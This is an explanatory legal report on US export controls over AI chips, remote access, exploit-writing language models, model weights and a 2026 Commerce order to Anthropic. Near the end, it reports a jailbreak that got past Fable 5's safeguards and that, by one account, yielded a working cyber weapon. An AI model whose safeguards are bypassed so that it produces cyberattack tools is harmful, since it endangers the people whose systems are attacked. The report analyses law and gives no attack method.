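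The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny a licence to send the same chips to a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company could use chips it did not own by renting computing power from a data centre abroad and sending its work over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

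The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows the gap through an end-use control, which requires a licence based on what the exporter knows about how an item will be used. According to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the control covers chips and servers in 3A090 and 4A090, except for separately controlled memory, and the related .z items, software and technology. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the items will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China.

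At 15,832 TPP each, about 758 H100s reach that limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so around 333 would be enough. Chips at several sites count together if the sites share resources and work as a unified whole. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements as "significant but contestable".

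The control still depends partly on what a chip was made for. The RTX 4070 Ti is not in 3A090, so a data centre that used only those cards would seem to fall outside the new rule, however many it had. One with enough L4s would be covered, even though an L4 is slower than a 4070 Ti.

A new exception also depends on purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The same chips can train a language model, so nobody can tell from their TPP or design whether the exception applies. The data centre's operator has to know what its customer is running. That may be difficult when the customer is a company such as ByteDance, which recommends videos on TikTok and also develops large language models. A customer could also start with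 recommendations and later use the chips for other work.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Other restrictions on Chinese companies abroad were already in force. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that they still needed a licence to supply advanced computing items to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries.

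The November rule uses the term "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "AI". The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the term to follow Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. An "SI semiconductor" in the new rule is an AI chip, which need not run a system more intelligent than people.

### Where "specially designed" still applies

The entries for software used to create these chips and computers still use the phrase "specially designed". ECCN 3D001 covers software "specially designed" for developing or producing the chips in 3A090, and 4D090 covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing the computers in 4A090. The classification of a program used to design one of these chips therefore depends on how the program was developed, even if the chip itself is controlled because of its speed.

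A program written specifically to design an accelerator above the limits is likely to have the "peculiarly responsible" properties that the definition requires. A commercial program for laying out many kinds of processor is more likely to fall outside the entry. It may also qualify for one of the definition's releases if its developer kept records showing that it was also meant for ordinary chips.

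AI servers also affect the "specially designed" test for other products. Paragraph (b)(3) can release a part that matches one in an AT-only product, but under Note 1 to the definition, products in .z paragraphs do not count as AT-only. An ordinary encrypted server in ECCN 5A992 can therefore support the release of a part it shares with a more strictly controlled machine, but a server in 5A992.z, which contains a controlled AI chip, cannot.

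## AI software and model weights

AI software has no equivalent of a chip's operations per second, so regulators have had more reason to control it by purpose. In January 2020, BIS did this for one kind of program. *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), a client alert from the law firm Akin Gump, calls this the first dual-use export control explicitly for a kind of AI software.

### Software for analysing satellite images

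The new entry, ECCN 0D521, covered geospatial imagery software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model that recognises objects in pictures. The network had to automate the analysis of geospatial images and point clouds, which are collections of data points in a coordinate system. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software also had to do all of the following:

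- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples
- reduce variation among the positive examples by standardising their scale, colour and rotation
- train the network on both sets of examples to detect the object
- use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching rotational patterns

The "specially designed" test works well for this entry because a developer is unlikely to build a program with all four functions by accident, and those functions are directly responsible for the program matching the entry's description. The entry would not cover a general library for training neural networks, which has no tools for marking vehicles in satellite images. But the detailed list also made the entry easy to avoid, since a company could remove the graphical interface and sell the rest.

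Some terms were still unclear. Akin Gump pointed out that the EAR does not define "geospatial", which might cover only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft or might also cover data from a car's laser sensors and a building's security cameras. "Rotational pattern" might describe any program that recognises an object from several angles, as image recognition programs commonly do.

The entry required a licence for every destination except Canada. It did not cover the technology for developing the software or the products that used it. Showing the source code to a foreign employee in the United States also required a licence, unless the employee was Canadian or had a status such as permanent residence. The requirement applied even if the employee had written the code.

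The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put the software in a temporary series for items that it wanted to control quickly. A classification in this series lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice if the United States has proposed the same control to the relevant multilateral regime. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the government sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from the international optics society SPIE, noted that adopting the proposal could have affected any of the 42 participating countries.

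BIS extended the control twice, until 6 January 2023. A longer extension would have required the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to publish a finding that it served national security or foreign policy. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a copy of the relevant table checked in June 2026, lists no amendment after January 2022. The table still includes the software, but it also includes an epoxy whose entry expired in 2016, so BIS evidently leaves expired entries in place. Braverman and Wong (2020) explained in *U.S. Adopts Strict Controls for Export of Certain Geo-Spatial Imagery Software Technology* that the software would revert to EAR99 if the Wassenaar states did not adopt the control. The software therefore appears to have been EAR99 since January 2023. The control seems to have lapsed for lack of international agreement, and nothing in its history suggests that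 exporters could not apply the test.

### A language model that can write exploits

A general-purpose language model is harder to classify. The most relevant entry is ECCN 4D004, which covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver "intrusion software". According to the law firm WSGR, the first part of the EAR's definition of that term covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. The software must also do something further, such as extract or change data. Many exploits (programs that use a weakness in other software) meet this definition.

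The member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on the first version of this control in 2013. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adopting it in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many warned that the wording was too broad and could cripple legitimate security research. The United States went back to the Wassenaar states, which narrowed the text in December 2017. BIS added 4D004 to its list in October 2021.

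Entry 4D004 covers the tools that produce, control or deliver exploits, but not the exploits themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that the entry covers tools for launching exploits, but not port scanners, protocol analysers or programs that find weaknesses without exploiting them. Many commercial attack-testing products are also outside 4D004 because they contain encryption and so fall under the encryption entry, 5D002.

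The FAQs do not discuss language models. The analysis from here to the discussion of model weights is an inference from the definition and BIS's general guidance, not an official interpretation. It concerns a hypothetical model that a company trains on a broad mix of text and code and that can write working exploits on request.

When an entry covers software for a particular function, the Bureau of Industry and Security directs exporters to paragraph (a)(1) of the definition. The question is therefore whether development gave the model properties "peculiarly responsible" for generating intrusion software. Using paragraph (a)(1) avoids an overly broad reading of paragraph (a)(2), which covers software "for use in or with" a listed commodity. The model runs on listed AI servers, so paragraph (a)(2) seems to cover it, but that reading would also make every other program for those servers, including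 a payroll program, "specially designed" to generate intrusion software.

There is a reasonable argument that a model that writes reliable exploits for well-defended systems meets (a)(1). Training is part of development, and (a)(1) does not depend on whether the developer wanted the resulting ability. The same ability can also be useful for ordinary programming, since (a)(1) is not an exclusive-use test. And unlike the garage-door opener in BIS's example, such a model is not too weak for the listed task.

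Part of BIS's example favours the developer. The transmitter that BIS would control also sends signals specific to blasting caps, whereas broad training on text and code gives a model nothing so specific to exploits. The model writes exploits with the same general skills it uses to write a payroll program. A compiler also helps people produce exploits, but it would be odd to call it "specially designed" for that purpose. Broad training alone probably does not meet the standard. The case becomes much closer if the company also trains the model on thousands of hacking exercises, even to help defenders.

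If (a)(1) does cover the model, the company can turn to the releases in paragraph (b), most obviously (b)(5), for general-purpose software. The model seems to qualify, but (b)(5) fits 4D004 badly, because the release depends on which products the developer expected the software to work in or with, whereas 4D004 concerns what the software does. A dedicated exploit generator that runs on any laptop was not developed for a particular product either. If that were enough, (b)(5) would release much of what 4D004 is supposed to control, so the words "general purpose" must also exclude software built for one listed task.

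The company would need documents from the time of development to support this release. Training and marketing plans for a broad range of work would help. Its safety tests may show that the company knew the model could write exploits, but this should not defeat the release, since (b)(5) concerns knowledge of the products in which the software will be used, not of everything it can do. A different reading would penalise developers for testing their models.

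Paragraph (b)(3) may offer a simpler answer. If the same model is already part of an office assistant that is EAR99 and in production, the company can rely on that product without proving what its engineers intended. Even a powerful model deliberately trained in exploits might qualify if the company sells it unchanged in such a product.

### How fine-tuning changes the answer

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a narrower task. Suppose a security company takes the general model, trains it on vulnerable programs paired with working exploits, and sells it as an exploit generator. The new training directly accounts for the listed function, so the model meets (a)(1). Paragraph (b)(5) does not exclude it, because the company developed it for that function. If it writes exploits better than the version in the office assistant, (b)(3) does not exclude it either, because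 that paragraph requires the two versions to have the same performance.

BIS could also argue that a model modified to generate intrusion software falls under 4D004 even if it qualifies for a release. The releases apply to the term "specially designed", and the entry includes the words "or modified" as an alternative to that term.

A version trained only to find weaknesses and suggest repairs should remain outside the control, like the scanners in BIS's guidance. Two models with the same origin and almost the same weights could therefore be classified differently. This makes sense when the training tasks are clearly different, but learning to find a weakness may also make a model better at exploiting it. The classification is even less clear if a company removes a general model's refusals for professional security testers, because the change only makes an existing skill available.

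Falling under 4D004 would not stop most sales, because the entry has its own licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which permits exports to most destinations. The exception generally excludes government customers in countries such as China and Russia. It also generally excludes most private customers there, unless they need the tool to fix weaknesses or respond to an attack. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

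### Whether weights are software or technology

The analysis so far treats the model as software, but its weights might instead count as technology. The EAR defines software as a collection of programs and technology as information for making or using an item. Weights do not fit either definition neatly, because they are numbers that have no effect until a program uses them, and a person could not learn how to build something by reading them.

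The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which describes AI models as "software programs" but places the weights in a new technology entry, 4E091. The two positions are compatible if the model is the complete program and the weights are information inside it. However, it is still uncertain how an exporter should classify a file of weights under an older entry such as 4D004.

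Whether weights are software or technology matters because paragraph (b) releases only software. If the weights in the exploit example were technology, the company could not use (b)(3) or (b)(5) for them. They would also fall outside 4D004, which covers only software, though BIS could look to 4E001, which covers technology for developing, producing or using the tools in 4D004 and technology for developing intrusion software. The weights of a general model do not obviously fit either description.

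The classification of weights also affects foreign staff in the United States. Under the EAR's "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply in the same way to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Weights are closer to object code than to source code, because people cannot easily read them. If weights count as technology, however, a company may need a licence before a foreign engineer can work with controlled weights.

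None of this matters for weights that anyone can download, because published software and technology are generally not subject to the EAR. The security company might therefore need a licence to sell its exploit generator to one foreign government, but would not need one after publishing the weights for everyone. This is hard to defend as a way of limiting harm, although controlling a file after publication would do little good.

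### Controlling weights by training compute

ECCN 4E091 applied, regardless of purpose, to the closed (unpublished) weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It excluded closed models less powerful than the best open ones. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed for 16-bit numbers would perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so ten thousand of them would need about 290 days to reach the threshold.

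The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. Developers often publish their architectures and supporting code, and competitors can sometimes work out the rest, but training new weights requires large clusters of chips. BIS also linked the progress of AI models to dramatic increases in computing power and data. It worried about harms including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance, and one general model might contribute to all of them. A purpose test would have missed such a model if its developer had intended it for office work. A developer can also count training operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

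But the number of operations used to train a model does not measure its abilities. A later model can match an earlier one with less computation if its developer finds a better training method. BIS gave the example of a dangerous model trained on chemical or biological data that could help people without expertise make weapons. The danger there comes largely from the data, so a specialised model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations. A small model fine-tuned to write exploits might also need far fewer. It would have been outside 4E091 but could fall under 4D004.

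The exclusion for models weaker than the best open ones was reasonable, since restricting an American company's model has little benefit when a better one is free to download. It also allowed a foreign developer to loosen the American control by publishing a stronger model.

The entry for model weights, 4E091, never had much practical effect. The rule gave companies until May 2025 to comply, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the change partly to protests from industry and allied governments about both the control on weights and the rule's wider system of worldwide licences. In August 2026, BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* still referred readers to 4E091 for the meaning of "model weights". BIS formally removed the entry on 19 November 2026. The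 weights of a general-purpose model are now probably EAR99 unless they fit another entry, so BIS has to rely mainly on end-use rules and letters to particular companies.

### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department, BIS's parent department, had already used such a letter before the entry disappeared. On 12 June 2026, it wrote to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

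The government acted after learning of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It added that the government already knew about them and other public models could find them too.

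Commerce did not publish the letter, and Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the EAR, as the most likely basis. That law authorises "is informed" letters for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often used such letters for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never for a restriction this broad.

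A second letter supports this account. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter as lifting a licence requirement for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, "including deemed exports and reexports". These are EAR terms, so Commerce was evidently treating the first letter as an export licence requirement. The second letter also lifted the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day.

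The legal dispute is about what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the weights, the models' answers, and access to the running models. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect foreign employees, including some whom Anthropic might need to fix the problem.

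A model's answers might qualify as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Under the existing cyber entries, an exploit that the model wrote would not itself fall under 4D004, but an explanation of how to develop one might fall under 4E001. That explanation would be exempt if the user was sharing it with the people responsible for fixing the vulnerability. This argument supports controls on certain answers, but Commerce would need a further reason to block all foreign users, such as evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous answers.

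The claim that access is itself an export is the weakest of the three. In its 2022 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that running attack-testing software from a server in the United States for a foreign client is not an export, and that the EAR does not control services. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

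Reddie explains that officials take the opposing view. They see access to a powerful model as a strategic transfer because it may give a foreign user much of the benefit of having the technology. That is a good reason for Congress to consider changing the law, but it does not show that a customer who receives an answer from a model has received the model.

The order also shows why a letter appeals to officials. Commerce did not have to decide whether Fable 5 was "specially designed" for cyberattacks, whether its weights were software, or how many operations had been used to train it. But it could also avoid explaining publicly why two Anthropic models needed a licence when, according to Anthropic, others had similar abilities.

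### The case for keeping purpose tests for narrow tools

These difficulties come mainly from general-purpose models. A developer can describe in a sentence the function of a program that controls exploits on other people's computers, or one that trains a network to find vehicles in satellite images, and the program's design and sales documents are likely to match that description. A training-compute limit would miss many such programs because they need little computation, and an end-use rule would apply only when the exporter knew enough about the customer.

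A purpose test also protects more ordinary work than a test of what software could do. If 4D004 covered every program capable of generating an exploit, it could include general language models and many programming tools. The existing entry can exclude scanners and other defensive software, but a covered tool does not become exempt just because its developers add a harmless feature.

The best objection to controlling software that only writes exploits is that a general model may now do the same work. If a foreign buyer can get equally good exploits from an uncontrolled language model, requiring a licence for the specialist product burdens its maker without denying the buyer much. The objection applies less to products that also deliver exploits, hide them from monitoring tools and manage many compromised computers at once, as long as buyers cannot easily assemble the same system from a general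 model and free software.
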